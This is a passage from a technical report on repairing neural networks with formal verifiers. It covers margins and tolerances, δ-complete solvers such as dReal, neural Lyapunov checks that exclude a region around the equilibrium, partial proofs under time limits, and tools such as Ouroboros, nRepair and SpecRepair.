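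The accepted network may also perform slightly worse than the best repair. If retraining finds a true minimum of J, the accepted network's J is no higher than that of the best network with margin ε on all of X, because the network with that margin also meets every stored constraint. In the model θ − x, the best repair has J = 1 and the loop ends with J between 1 and 1.1.

Training a real network to a stricter threshold may make it worse outside the region that the specification covers. If f changes by at most G per unit of input, raising it to ε at one input makes it positive at every input within a distance of ε/G. Property φ2, for example, applies only beyond a certain distance from the intruder. Just below that distance, it may be correct to rate "clear of conflict" worst, and a repair with a large margin could change the score there too.

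## Accepting a small violation of the specification

A repair loop can keep the training target at f ≥ 0 and lower the acceptance threshold, instead of training to a stricter target. It stops once the verifier proves f ≥ −δ on all allowed inputs, where δ is a small tolerance. Optimisation researchers call a solution ε-feasible if it violates its constraints by at most ε. This report uses δ for the tolerance, as is common in work on solvers, because ε already denotes the margin.

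### The model θ − x with a tolerance of 0.1

With δ = 0.1, the verifier searches for inputs where θ − x is below −0.1, so any x it returns is greater than θ + 0.1. Retraining sets θ to this x, so each removal raises θ by more than 0.1. After at most nine removals, θ is above 0.9 and the verifier accepts the model. The final θ lies between 0.9 and 1. At θ = 0.9, the model still violates the original specification on every input above 0.9, which is a tenth of the range, and the violation reaches 0.1 at x = 1.

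The hand-picked sequence that kept θ below 1/2 runs out after three removals, as it did with a margin of 0.1.

The tolerance has to be part of the verifier's query, because the worst violation can be much larger than the one the verifier reports. Suppose the verifier still searched for any f below 0, and the loop stopped when the reported violation was smaller than 0.1. The second counterexample in the original sequence is x = 1/4, where f is −1/12. The loop would stop there with θ = 1/6, although f is −5/6 at x = 1.

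Unlike a margin, a tolerance cannot rule out a valid repair. Any weights that satisfy the specification also satisfy every constraint the loop stores, even if the only repair is θ = 1, which meets the specification with no slack. If retraining finds a global minimum of J, the accepted network's J is no higher than that of the best repair. However, a tolerance can make the loop accept a network when no repair exists. This happens if θ may not exceed 0.95 and an early-exit verifier returns x = 0.92, which leads the loop to accept θ = 0.92.

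A tolerance also shortens the final proof. The network f = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) has a minimum of exactly 0 on inputs from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic could not prove it safe however finely it split the range. With δ = 0.01, eight boxes are enough, the same number as for a network with a margin of 0.01. Loose bounds require a much larger tolerance. The network b − |x| is safe at b = 1, but its interval bound is −1, so the loop would accept it without splitting only if δ were at least 1.

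### Solvers that always halt

Some solvers have a tolerance built in. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), Gao, Avigad and Clarke defined what such a solver can guarantee. Its input is a formula, such as "x lies between 0 and 1 and θ − x is below 0", and it looks for values that make the formula true. A δ-complete procedure always halts with one of two answers:

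- *unsat*: no values make the formula true.
- *δ-sat*: some values make the formula true after every comparison in it has been loosened by δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

When both statements are true, the procedure may give either answer. With δ = 0.01, the query for the model θ − x loosens to "θ − x is at most 0.01", which gives three cases:

| θ | Lowest f | Solution to the original query? | Solution to the loosened query? | Permitted answer |
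|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | yes | yes | δ-sat |
| 1.005 | 0.005 | no | yes | either |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | no | no | unsat |

The error is one-sided. "Unsat" proves the original specification in full, whereas "δ-sat" may concern a model that satisfies it.

Gao and colleagues prove that such procedures exist for formulas whose variables have bounded ranges. The formulas may include polynomials, exponentials, sines, maxima and solutions of many differential equations, so they can describe ReLU networks. In the proof, they lay a grid over the variables' ranges, fine enough that no function changes by more than δ/4 between neighbouring points, and evaluate the formula approximately at each point. The exact problem is undecidable once sines are allowed, meaning no program can solve every case.

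Practical solvers such as dReal use intervals instead of a grid. They discard ranges that cannot contain a solution and halve the rest. If x − y² must be 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, the solver can discard every y above 2, since y² would exceed 4 and x is at most 2. When a remaining box of ranges is so small that the functions hardly vary on it, the solver stops and returns "δ-sat". The solver is guaranteed to halt, but not within a practical time. With exponentials and trigonometric functions, even the loosened problem is NP-complete, so a repair loop can still time out before the solver finishes.

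### How the loosened answer stalls a loop

An input returned with "δ-sat" only has to satisfy the loosened query, so it may be spurious even when the model is far from safe. Suppose the solver's error is 0.01. At θ = 0.3, the input x = 1 violates the specification by 0.7. But x = 0.295, where f is 0.005, also satisfies the loosened query, so the solver may return it instead. This input is spurious, so retraining on it leaves θ at 0.3, and the next query may return the same input.

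To prove theorems, Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the solver's error whenever it answers "δ-sat". This works if f has a positive minimum, because the error eventually falls below that minimum and only "unsat" remains correct. At θ = 1 the minimum is 0, so "δ-sat" stays a permitted answer at every positive error, and the reductions may never end.

In a repair loop, spurious inputs waste time but cannot cause a false acceptance, which requires "unsat". They can do more damage in the algorithm of Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*. It searches for parameters θ that satisfy a condition for all x, but it keeps a whole box of possible parameters instead of one candidate:

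1. Look for an x that violates the condition for some θ in the box.
2. Remove the parameters that fail at this x. If θ lies between 0 and 2 and x is 0.7, the box shrinks to the range from 0.7 to 2.
3. Repeat until there is no counterexample or the box stops shrinking.
4. If the remaining box is small enough, return it as the answer. Otherwise cut it in half and continue with both halves.

Step 2 may remove nothing when x is spurious. The algorithm then relies on halving alone and can return a tiny box around θ = 0.3, which satisfies neither the original condition nor the loosened one.

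In this algorithm, "δ-sat" means that the search has found acceptable parameters, so the loosening can let through slightly unsafe solutions. It can cause false alarms in a query for violations, where "δ-sat" means that the verifier has not accepted the network.

### Double-sided error control

Kong and colleagues prevent spurious counterexamples by making the query stricter than the tolerance requires. They ask for an input at which f is at most −ε, where ε is now an amount added to the query and not a training margin. The inner solver answers this query with its own error δ′. To guarantee f ≥ −δ at the end, the three numbers must satisfy

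0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

Each inequality comes from a different requirement. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.02, all three hold.

*The solver must halt.* The theorem on δ-complete procedures requires a positive error, hence 0 < δ′.

*Every counterexample must be genuine.* When the solver returns an input, it guarantees only that f ≤ −ε + δ′ at that input. With the numbers above, f is at most −0.03, which is a real violation. If ε were 0.02 and δ′ were 0.05, the solver could return an input with f = 0.03, which is not a violation. To rule this out, −ε + δ′ must be negative, which means δ′ < ε.

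*An accepted network must stay within the tolerance.* When the solver returns "unsat" with ε = 0.05, f is above −0.05 everywhere, and therefore above −0.1. If ε were 0.2, the loop could accept a network with a violation of 0.15, which exceeds the tolerance of δ = 0.1. Requiring ε < δ prevents this, although ε = δ would also be enough for this step.

For a range of small violations, the solver may give either answer. If the lowest value of f is −0.04, for example, it may accept the network, because no input reaches −0.05, or it may return the input at −0.04. Both answers are useful, because accepting the network is within the tolerance and the returned input gives retraining a real violation to correct.

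Kong and colleagues built the method on top of dReal and tested it on 24 optimisation problems with known minima. These problems fit the same form, because x is a minimum if f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y. They set δ to 0.0001, ε to 0.99δ and δ′ to 0.98δ. One function, Ripple 1, has 252,004 local minima, which ordinary gradient descent would get stuck in.

They also used a fast local optimiser to move each counterexample to a nearby point with a larger violation. This made the solver faster on 21 of the 24 problems in their results table (they report 20 of 23 in the text). The median speed-up was about 2, and the largest was 252, on a problem that took half a second without local optimisation. With it, the value found was within 0.0001 of the listed minimum on 22 problems. On the other two, the value was off by about 0.0004 and 0.0006, more than the chosen δ, so either the listed minima or the solver's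 results are less exact than one would expect from the theorem.

In two further tests, the solver searched for Lyapunov functions with three unknown coefficients. It took 44 seconds for a pendulum and 27 seconds for a system whose dynamics vary with time, both with δ = 0.05. The pendulum formula required two expressions to be at least 0.5 away from zero. Loosening this by 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.45, so the original conditions still hold. The formula for the time-varying system required only that the expressions have the right sign, so loosening it could in principle admit a slightly wrong function.

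These tests have far fewer parameters than network repair. Halving a box of three coefficients is practical, but an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. The inequalities also apply to an ordinary repair loop because they concern only the query for counterexamples, not how the loop searches for weights.

### Lyapunov functions and the region around the target

In both Lyapunov tests, the solver did not check states within 0.1 of the target. Such exclusions are common. They loosen the specification by applying the condition to fewer inputs but, unlike a tolerance on f, keep the condition exact.

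A Lyapunov function V is similar to energy. It is 0 at an equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. The equilibrium is then asymptotically stable, which means that a system that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually converges to it. Both V and its rate of change approach 0 near the equilibrium, so any positive solver error can cause false alarms there.

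In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), Chang, Roohi and Gao train a network V and a controller together, with a loss that penalises states where V is negative or rises. dReal then searches for violations, which are added to the training samples, and the loop ends when dReal returns "unsat". The query excludes a ball around the equilibrium by requiring the sum of the squared state variables to be at least a constant, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.25 during training. They checked the results again with smaller values.

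| Task | Radius of the region checked | Constant in the final check | Radius left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Following a circular path | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Balancing a two-link robot | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

For the two-link robot, the excluded ball's radius is a fifth of the whole region's, though Chang and colleagues describe the ball as tiny and physically insignificant. (In their pseudocode they call the constant itself the radius, which would make the balls much smaller.) They keep spurious counterexamples as extra samples because these do not affect the correctness of the result. To reduce their number, they recommend a solver error far below the constant. For the robot and a fourth task, a hovering ducted fan, they also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which weakens the guarantee for those two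 tasks in a second way.

### What the excluded ball leaves of stability

Chang and colleagues call the resulting systems provably stable, but a check that leaves out a ball around the equilibrium does not prove asymptotic stability. Consider a system with one state x that changes at the rate 0.01x − x³, and let V = x². Then V changes at the rate 2x²(0.01 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1. A check that excludes states within 0.2 of the equilibrium at x = 0 therefore succeeds. But V rises when |x| is between 0 and 0.1, so the equilibrium is unstable, and a system that starts at x = 0.001 drifts away from 0 and settles at 0.1.

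Such a check can establish *practical stability*, meaning that the system comes close to the equilibrium and stays close. How close depends on the shape of V. Suppose V = x² + 100y² and the check excludes a ball of radius 0.1. The highest value of V in the ball is 1, at x = 0 and y = 0.1. The system may leave the ball after entering it, but V falls whenever the system is outside the ball, so V cannot rise above 1. The set where V is at most 1 extends to x = 1, ten times as far as the ball. If that set reaches beyond the region the solver checked, even this weaker guarantee fails.

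*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) states that leaving out a small neighbourhood can give practical stability under suitable extra conditions, but does not establish asymptotic stability.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes a set of the form V ≤ c₁ instead of a ball. The network V need not be exactly 0 at the equilibrium, so some violations close to the equilibrium are unavoidable. Li and colleagues set c₁ only slightly above V's value there and search for violations in the band between c₁ and a higher limit c₂. Since V decreases over time on the edge of the excluded set, the system cannot leave that set after entering it, even if there are violations inside. This removes the problem with elongated sets but does not prove convergence to the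 equilibrium itself. Li and colleagues verify the band with α,β-CROWN, which they report to be 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify.

A separate argument for the excluded region can restore the full claim. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) studies systems that are linear on each of several pieces of the state space. The excluded region lies within the piece around the equilibrium. A solver proves that every path reaches that region, and the eigenvalues of the local linear system determine whether the path then converges to the equilibrium.

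For smooth systems, the check near the equilibrium can be rewritten to avoid numbers that shrink to 0. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + x² and V is x². At x = 0.01, V changes at a rate of about −0.0002, which a solver with an error of 0.001 cannot distinguish from 0. Dividing the rate by x² gives −2 + 2x, which the solver can easily confirm is at most −1 for every x up to 0.5. For the unstable system above, the same division gives 0.02 − 2x², which is positive near 0, so the rewritten check correctly fails.

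*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) does something similar for systems with several variables. It splits the dynamics into a linear part and a remainder g, then uses the mean value theorem to replace a condition on g with one on its derivative. The derivative is 0 at the equilibrium and must stay below a positive limit, which leaves room for numerical error. The software tool *LyZNet* (2024) uses the same kind of reformulation because dReal would otherwise return counterexamples close to the equilibrium.

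More recent work combines the two kinds of check. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) first derives a ball in which V is guaranteed to decrease, then verifies the rest separately. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the inner region with a mathematical bound and the outer one with dReal or α,β-CROWN. Together, the two checks prove that every state in the verified set converges to the equilibrium. The exclusion therefore doesn't have to weaken the final claim, as long as the two checks leave no gap.

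### How the two thresholds work together

A margin and a tolerance limit the number of rounds for the same reason. Let T be the training target and A the acceptance threshold. A rejected network has f below A at some input, and every later candidate must have f at least T at that input. The termination proof for margins therefore still holds with the gap T − A in place of ε, so the loop must stop under the same assumptions.

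The guarantee depends on A alone, because acceptance means that f is at least A everywhere, whatever the target was. The model θ − x shows both effects:

| Training target T | Acceptance threshold A | Most removals possible | Final θ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit | 1, if the loop stops | f ≥ 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 1 to 1.1 | f ≥ 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 10 | 0.95 to 1.05 | f ≥ −0.05 |
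| 0 | −0.1 | 9 | 0.9 to 1 | f ≥ −0.1 |

A loop that tolerates violations of up to δ can still enforce the original specification by tightening it by δ. It replaces f with f − δ and accepts when f − δ ≥ −δ, which is the same as f ≥ 0. This is equivalent to training with a margin of δ.

The same change works with double-sided error control. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.02, the solver now searches for inputs at which f is at most 0.05, and f is at most 0.07 at any input it returns. Such an input may satisfy the original specification, but f is still below the training target of 0.1, so retraining has something to correct. An "unsat" result proves that f is above 0.05 everywhere, which is stronger than the original specification.

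In the untightened version, a returned input has f of at most −(ε − δ′), so the solver's error δ′ leaves a guaranteed gap of only ε − δ′ between successive candidates. With Kong and colleagues' ratios, this gap is a hundredth of δ. For θ − x with δ = 0.1, each removal might then raise θ by only 0.001, and the loop could need 1,000 removals. With ε = 0.09 and δ′ = 0.01, it needs at most 12. However, a smaller solver error usually makes each query slower.

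Tightening a condition works only if a network can meet the stricter version. Some conditions, such as y₁ = y₂, cannot be tightened at all. This equality consists of two inequalities, y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0, and raising both limits to δ makes them contradict each other. For an equality, a numerical check may be able to confirm only the loosened form |y₁ − y₂| ≤ δ.

### When a violation of δ matters

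Gao and colleagues suggest that users set δ to the error their system is meant to tolerate. They argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny disturbance can hardly count as safe in practice. This is a good reason to treat "δ-sat" as a warning and to prefer the tightened specification, which leaves room for disturbances. It doesn't justify accepting a network that already violates the original specification.

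Whether the violation is harmless depends on what f measures. If f is the distance to another aircraft in metres minus the required 150, then f ≥ −0.1 guarantees a distance of at least 149.9 metres. Few people would object if the required distance already included a safety allowance and the position sensors were accurate only to about a metre. Changing the requirement to 150.1 metres, with the same tolerance, would guarantee the original 150.

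For a classifier, f is often the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If the correct class scores 5.00 and a wrong one 5.05, the violation is only 0.05, but the network gives the wrong answer. A tolerance of 0.1 permits this error on any number of inputs. The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by ten turns a violation of 0.5 into one of 0.05, which the loop would accept, although every classification stays the same. Retraining could therefore bring violations within the tolerance by shrinking the scores, without correcting any wrong answers.

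The ACAS Xu property φ2 also compares scores, but a slight violation of it has less effect. The violation makes "clear of conflict" the worst-rated advisory by a small amount, which need not change the system's output because the system issues the best-rated advisory. An equally small violation of a property that requires a particular advisory to be the best-rated would change which advisory the system issues.

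Errors can also accumulate when a condition has to hold at every moment. A Lyapunov function V, for example, must fall continuously. If the verifier proves only that V rises by no more than 0.01 per second, V may increase by 1 in 100 seconds, and the system may leave the region where the proof applies. The safe choice is to tighten the condition enough that V still falls despite the solver's error.

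## Stopping at a time limit with part of the input verified

A tolerance lowers the bound on f that the verifier has to prove. A repair loop that runs out of time can instead keep the requirement f ≥ 0 and report the part of X where the verifier has already proved it.

A verifier that splits the input region proves the specification box by box, and each proof holds independently of the others. If 990 of 1,000 boxes have been verified at the time limit, reporting only "timeout" discards 990 valid proofs. A list of the 10 unverified boxes would show where to retrain, where a slower verifier might be worth trying, and which inputs to keep away from the network in the meantime.

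The main objection is that people may mistake a mostly verified network for a safe one. Wei and colleagues insist on full compliance for networks inside databases and operating systems, because violations there can have severe consequences. Anyone reporting a partial result should therefore list the unverified boxes as well as their share of the total.

### What each limit lets the user conclude

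A *limit per verifier call* ends only the query that exceeds it. The user learns nothing from that query, but all other answers for the same weights remain valid. The annual verification competition uses such limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, whoever proposes a benchmark sets them, and in 2026 they could total at most six hours per benchmark, enough for six queries of one hour or 100 of 3.6 minutes.

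The organisers divide each tool's points by those of the best tool on the same benchmark, so readers cannot tell from a score how many queries the tool left unsolved. A tool that settles 40 of 100 queries scores the full 100 if no other tool does better. Tools also get no bonus for speed, so one with a high score may still do poorly under the shorter limits that a loop with many queries may need.

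A *limit on rounds* ends the loop after a set number of retraining steps, however long they take. If the last step was a verification that returned a genuine counterexample, the current network is unsafe. If the last step was retraining, the current network has been checked only against its stored counterexamples. SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, has such a limit. It searches for counterexamples with an optimiser before calling the verifier, so a run can reach the limit without any verifier call and have no partial proof to report.

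A limit on the whole run can end it at any point. The loop should then return the last network it fully or partly verified, with the boxes proved for exactly those weights, so it has to save both before retraining changes the weights. Dong, Wang and colleagues allowed one hour for each repair in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020). On ACAS Xu, verification took up 99.98% of the repair time, so this was in effect a limit on verification. They also let their tool modify at most 5% of the neurons, each at most 50 times. When a run reaches this cap, a repair within it may still exist, because the tool picks neurons greedily and can miss a small repair.

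A proof of a controller's safety can also cover only a limited number of time steps. Kresse and colleagues try to prove that a controller stays safe forever. If their procedure reaches its limit of T control steps before finding such a proof, it returns a controller proven safe for only those T steps. In every run on a car-following task with T = 200, the procedure proved the controller safe for all time.

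### Proved, violated and undecided boxes

Verification by parts sorts the input region into three lists:

1. Run the verifier on a box, starting with the whole of X.
2. If it finds a proof, add the box to the proved list.
3. If it finds a genuine counterexample, add the box to the violated list, or halve it to see how much of it is safe.
4. If it finds neither, halve the box and return to step 1 with each half.
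5. When time runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size, list the rest as undecided.

The result guarantees that f is at least 0 on every input in the proved boxes, but not elsewhere. A violated box contains at least one unsafe input, but its other inputs may all be safe.

nRepair, a tool by Dong and colleagues, repairs each unproved part of the input region separately. It splits the region until the verifier DeepPoly proves a part or allows no further split. A solver then looks for a counterexample in each part that remains unproved. For each of these parts, nRepair copies the network and changes the outputs of a few neurons in the copy until DeepPoly proves the part. In use, a gate sends each input to the copy for its part, or to the original network if that part has no copy. Because the original network still handles the other parts, their proofs remain valid.

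On 36 ACAS Xu networks, this repaired an average of 98.46% of the parts that needed repair. Repair failed for six parts across four networks, so the other 32 networks were completely repaired. The percentage does not account for the size of the parts, so it is not a share of the input volume. The published algorithm has no step for the undecided case, where DeepPoly cannot prove a part and the solver finds no counterexample in it.

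Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in a part without a repair. Checking whether an input lies in a box takes only a few comparisons, but the alarm needs a fallback that supplies an acceptable output. If the fallback meets the specification on all violated and undecided boxes, the network, alarm and fallback together satisfy it on all of X. For ACAS Xu, the obvious fallback is the original lookup table, but storing it would take up the 2 GB that the networks were meant to save.

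Wei and colleagues raise similar objections to rules that override a network's output. Such rules slow down a network that people may have chosen for its speed, and someone has to update them whenever the network changes. Some requirements, such as that a scheduler must never leave a job waiting forever, also do not translate into a rule about single outputs.

### Why 95% of the volume is not a 95% chance of safety

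Take the model θ − x with inputs from 0 to 1, and suppose that time runs out when the verifier has proved it safe for every x up to 0.95. The proved boxes then cover 95% of the volume, which in one dimension is just the length. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input is safe with a probability of at least 95%. Other distributions give other guarantees:

| Distribution of inputs | Chance that an input lies in the proved part |
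|---|---|
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 95% |
| density 2x, which favours larger inputs | 90.3% |
| density 10x⁹, which puts about two thirds of inputs above 0.9 | 59.9% |
| all inputs above 0.95 | 0% |

If no set of inputs is more than c times as likely as under the uniform distribution, the undecided 5% of the volume has a probability of at most 0.05c. For the density 2x, c is 2, so an input falls in the verified part with a probability of at least 90%. At c = 20, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Real inputs may even occupy a set with no volume. For example, an aircraft that always flies at the same speed uses only one slice of the ACAS Xu input box, and that whole slice could be undecided.

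Undecided boxes also tend to lie where f is close to 0, so they are not a random sample of X. Kresse and colleagues proved their car-following results for starting states that fill about 96% of the relevant safe region. They used only boxes entirely on the safe side of a boundary beyond which no braking can prevent a collision, so the missing 4% runs along that boundary, where a late reaction is most dangerous.

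Conversely, in another of their tasks, with a simulated car, the original controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier could not prove it safe. After a repair changed 39 cells of the controller, the verifier could prove it safe, but the sampled runs almost never visited several of the changed regions. If the sampled runs represent real use, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The verified volume alone could not support such a claim because it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

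Verified volume is hard to interpret when a network has many inputs. A proof that covers 99% of each input's range covers 95.1% of the volume with five inputs, but only 0.04% with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

### Ouroboros and its minimum box size

Ouroboros, the tool of Wei and colleagues, accepts a partial proof when the specification itself allows exceptions. It keeps two running totals, one for proved volume and one for failed volume. With a threshold of 95%, it works as follows:

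1. Take a box from the list and run the verifier Neurify on it.
2. If the proof succeeds, add the box to the proved volume, and accept the network once this reaches 95%.
3. If the proof fails and the box is smaller than a minimum size, add it to the failed volume, and reject the network once this exceeds 5%.
4. If the proof fails on a larger box, halve it along its longest side and put both halves on the list.

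(The published pseudocode uses one name for both the whole region and the current box. Read literally, it could accept a network after proving only half of X, but the text makes clear that the threshold applies to the whole region.)

If the verifier is sound, an accepted network satisfies the specification on at least 95% of the volume, but a rejected one may too. Suppose θ is 0.96 in the model θ − x, so that 96% of inputs are safe. The tool proves the range from 0 to 0.9375 by repeated halving, which leaves a box of width 0.0625. With a minimum size of 0.05, it halves this box once more, fails to prove either half, and rejects the model because 6.25% of the range remains unproven. With a minimum size of 0.02, it halves the box twice, proves the inputs up to 0.953125, and accepts the model.

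The minimum size also limits the number of boxes. If X has volume 1 and the tool halves only boxes of volume m or more, every final box has a volume of at least m/2, so there are at most 2/m final boxes, or 100 for m = 0.02. A smaller m causes fewer wrong rejections but takes more verifier calls.

By default, Ouroboros assumes that all inputs are equally likely, but users can supply another distribution. One of its tests uses a Bloom filter that predicts from latitude and longitude whether a crime occurred at a location in Boston. Under the default, a 2.5% limit on false positives is measured by area on the map. If most queries concern the city centre, users may see a very different false positive rate.

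Ouroboros uses the same kind of halving to prove monotonicity, meaning that an output never falls as a given input rises. It bounds the network's slope on each box and halves the box if the slope might have the wrong sign. Wei and colleagues claim that this must end, because a network has finitely many activation functions and so finitely many linear pieces. The conclusion does not follow, because the halved boxes need not line up with those pieces. Consider, for x between 0 and 1,

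y = ReLU(6x − 2) − ReLU(3x − 1).

The slope is 0 below x = 1/3 and 3 above it, so y never falls. On any box with 1/3 in its interior, the first ReLU adds a slope between 0 and 6 and the second subtracts a slope between 0 and 3. A verifier that bounds them separately can only show that the total slope is between −3 and 6, however narrow the box is. Repeated halving produces only endpoints whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, so it never cuts at 1/3 and one box always fails verification.

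A cut at exactly 1/3 would finish the proof with two boxes. With several inputs, the border between two linear pieces can run diagonally, and no finite set of boxes can follow a diagonal exactly. Fixing the sign of each ReLU, as exact solvers do, avoids this problem because the cases then match the linear pieces. In practice, Ouroboros stops searching when boxes reach a minimum width, and it would reject this network even though it is monotone.

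### Training networks that are quicker to verify

Training can also reduce the number of cases a verifier has to examine by making more ReLUs stable. A ReLU is stable on a box if its input has the same sign throughout, so the verifier can treat it as linear there. Reducing the number of unstable ReLUs from 30 to 10 cuts the possible sign combinations from about a billion to 1,024.

ReLU stability training adds a penalty for unstable units to the loss. A ReLU is unstable when the lower bound l on its input is negative and the upper bound u is positive, so one simple penalty is max(0, −l·u). For l = −0.1 and u = 2, the penalty is 0.2, and its gradient pushes l upwards 20 times as strongly as it pushes u downwards. Training therefore mainly moves the bound already close to 0.

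The guarantee stays the same, but the network becomes less flexible. If every ReLU were stable on the whole of X, the network would be linear there, which is too simple for most tasks. The restriction matters less on small boxes, since the network can still be a different linear function on each one.

Wei and colleagues saw signs that training affects verification time. Their network for estimating the size of database queries was slow to verify at first, which they attribute to its lack of robustness. After training on examples drawn from the specification, it passed the next verification. They did not measure how many ReLUs were stable, so ReLU stability may not explain the change.

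Another way is to choose an architecture that is easy to analyse. Verifying the cell-based controllers of Kresse and colleagues requires no bounds on ReLUs. A loop of verification and fine-tuning took 25 seconds on average for these controllers and 1,760 seconds for ReLU controllers on the same task. The two loops used different verifiers, so the architecture may account for only part of the difference.

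### Repairs under a deadline

Time limits are especially tight when a system is already in use. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that meet new obstacles after deployment. Each controller has a barrier certificate B, a function of the system's state that is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe one. A further condition ensures that B cannot rise from 0 or less to above 0 in one step, so the system never becomes unsafe. A new obstacle adds unsafe states where B might be 0 or less, so the proof no longer holds.

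Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first change only the last layer of the certificate, which is a linear programming problem. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well. If this second stage runs out of time, the run continues and they retrain both within the box. A final check covers the steps in which the system enters or leaves the box.

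The experiments covered four control tasks, with five obstacles added to each one after another, for 20 cases in total. Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch failed to finish within 7,200 seconds in 17 cases. Local repair succeeded in all 20, taking 11 to 932 seconds. Changing the last layer was enough in 15 cases, three also needed changes to the controller, and two needed local retraining. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

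A global repair may still exist despite the 17 timeouts. Retraining also started from scratch, whereas local repair could reuse a certificate that was still valid almost everywhere. The experiment therefore compares reuse with a fresh start as much as local changes with global ones. It would be fairer to compare local repair with fine-tuning the whole existing controller and certificate. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 comes from only three cases, in which local repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster.

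The size of the box also affects whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. On one task, repair failed with a box 0.6 times the default size. At the default size, a last-layer change took 12 seconds, but a box 1.4 times that size forced local retraining, which took 403 seconds.

Lv and colleagues also tested a shield, a guard that monitors the system as it runs and intervenes when necessary. In 200 runs of one task with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds, while local repair took 96 seconds, including the time to make the repairs. A guard on undecided boxes can likewise be the slower choice if the system keeps entering those boxes.

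Kresse and colleagues report a case in which more time would not have helped. They repaired a ReLU controller for the car-following task with REASSURE, which adds a small patch network for the unsafe regions. The patch had 2,350 parameters and changed the controller's actions far less than fine-tuning did. However, their verifier, NCubeV, does not support the patched network's architecture, so they could not prove that the car stays safe over time. They did obtain proofs for the fine-tuned ReLU controllers, which kept their original architecture. If a proof is needed, it is therefore worth checking that the verifier can handle the networks a repair method produces before choosing that method.

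## Two disputed points: why repairs fail, and whether verdicts near the boundary hold

More time helps only when a repair failed because it ran out of time. A repair can also fail because retraining cannot remove the counterexamples, or because no model of the chosen kind satisfies the specification. These causes cannot be distinguished from the success rate alone. A loop can also end with a "proof" for a network that still violates the specification, which is harder to notice than a failed repair. The risk of this is highest when f is close to 0.

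### Impossible repairs and avoidable failures

Boetius and colleagues used quadratic programming to repair straight-line index models, which are so simple that this method can tell whether a repair exists. Their ten indexes each covered 190,000 random integers between 0 and a million. Each index had ten blocks with one line per block, for a total of 100 lines.

Quadratic programming repaired 72 lines with an error limit of 100 positions and 97 with a limit of 150. For the other 28 lines at the first limit and 3 at the second, no suitable repair exists, except any that the method's tiny margin excluded. Boetius and colleagues also ran two repair loops, SpecRepair and their own version of Ouroboros, on the same lines. Whenever a loop failed on a line that quadratic programming could repair, the failure was avoidable.

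| Loop | Limit | Succeeded | No suitable line exists | Missed a suitable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 100 | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| SpecRepair | 150 | 94 | 3 | 3 |
| Ouroboros | 100 | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| Ouroboros | 150 | 77 | 3 | 20 |

At the limit of 100, two thirds of SpecRepair's 42 failures were on lines where no repair was possible. Where a repair was possible, SpecRepair succeeded on 81% of lines and Ouroboros on 42%. Both percentages include lines that satisfied the specification from the start, so the rates for lines that needed a repair are probably lower.

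A specification that one model cannot meet may still be reasonable, since a different model might meet it. The positions of random keys never follow a straight line exactly. In a block of 19,000 keys, the number of keys in the lower half of the range typically varies by about 70, so errors near 100 are to be expected. In a block of 625 keys, the variation is only about 12. Boetius and colleagues also built 50 indexes, each with 304 blocks of about 625 keys, and found no line that violated its specification. However, using more lines moved the problem to the small network that assigns keys to blocks, which now violated its own specification, although it had not done so with ten blocks.

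### What stopped the two loops

The verifier, which was ERAN in both loops, probably did not cause the avoidable failures. The specification consists of about 19,000 short ranges of keys per line, and checking both ends of a range is enough to determine whether it contains a violation. Boetius and colleagues do not say whether ERAN returned the worst violation or the first one it found, but the choice makes little difference here. A range spans about ten integers on average, over which the prediction changes by only about two positions.

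The stopping rules are a more likely cause. Boetius and colleagues allowed SpecRepair two rounds and Ouroboros five. Under their termination proof for linear models, repair can take one removal for each end of each range, or tens of thousands in total, so two rounds may not be enough even if every step works perfectly. An error of one or two positions could also remain after so few rounds.

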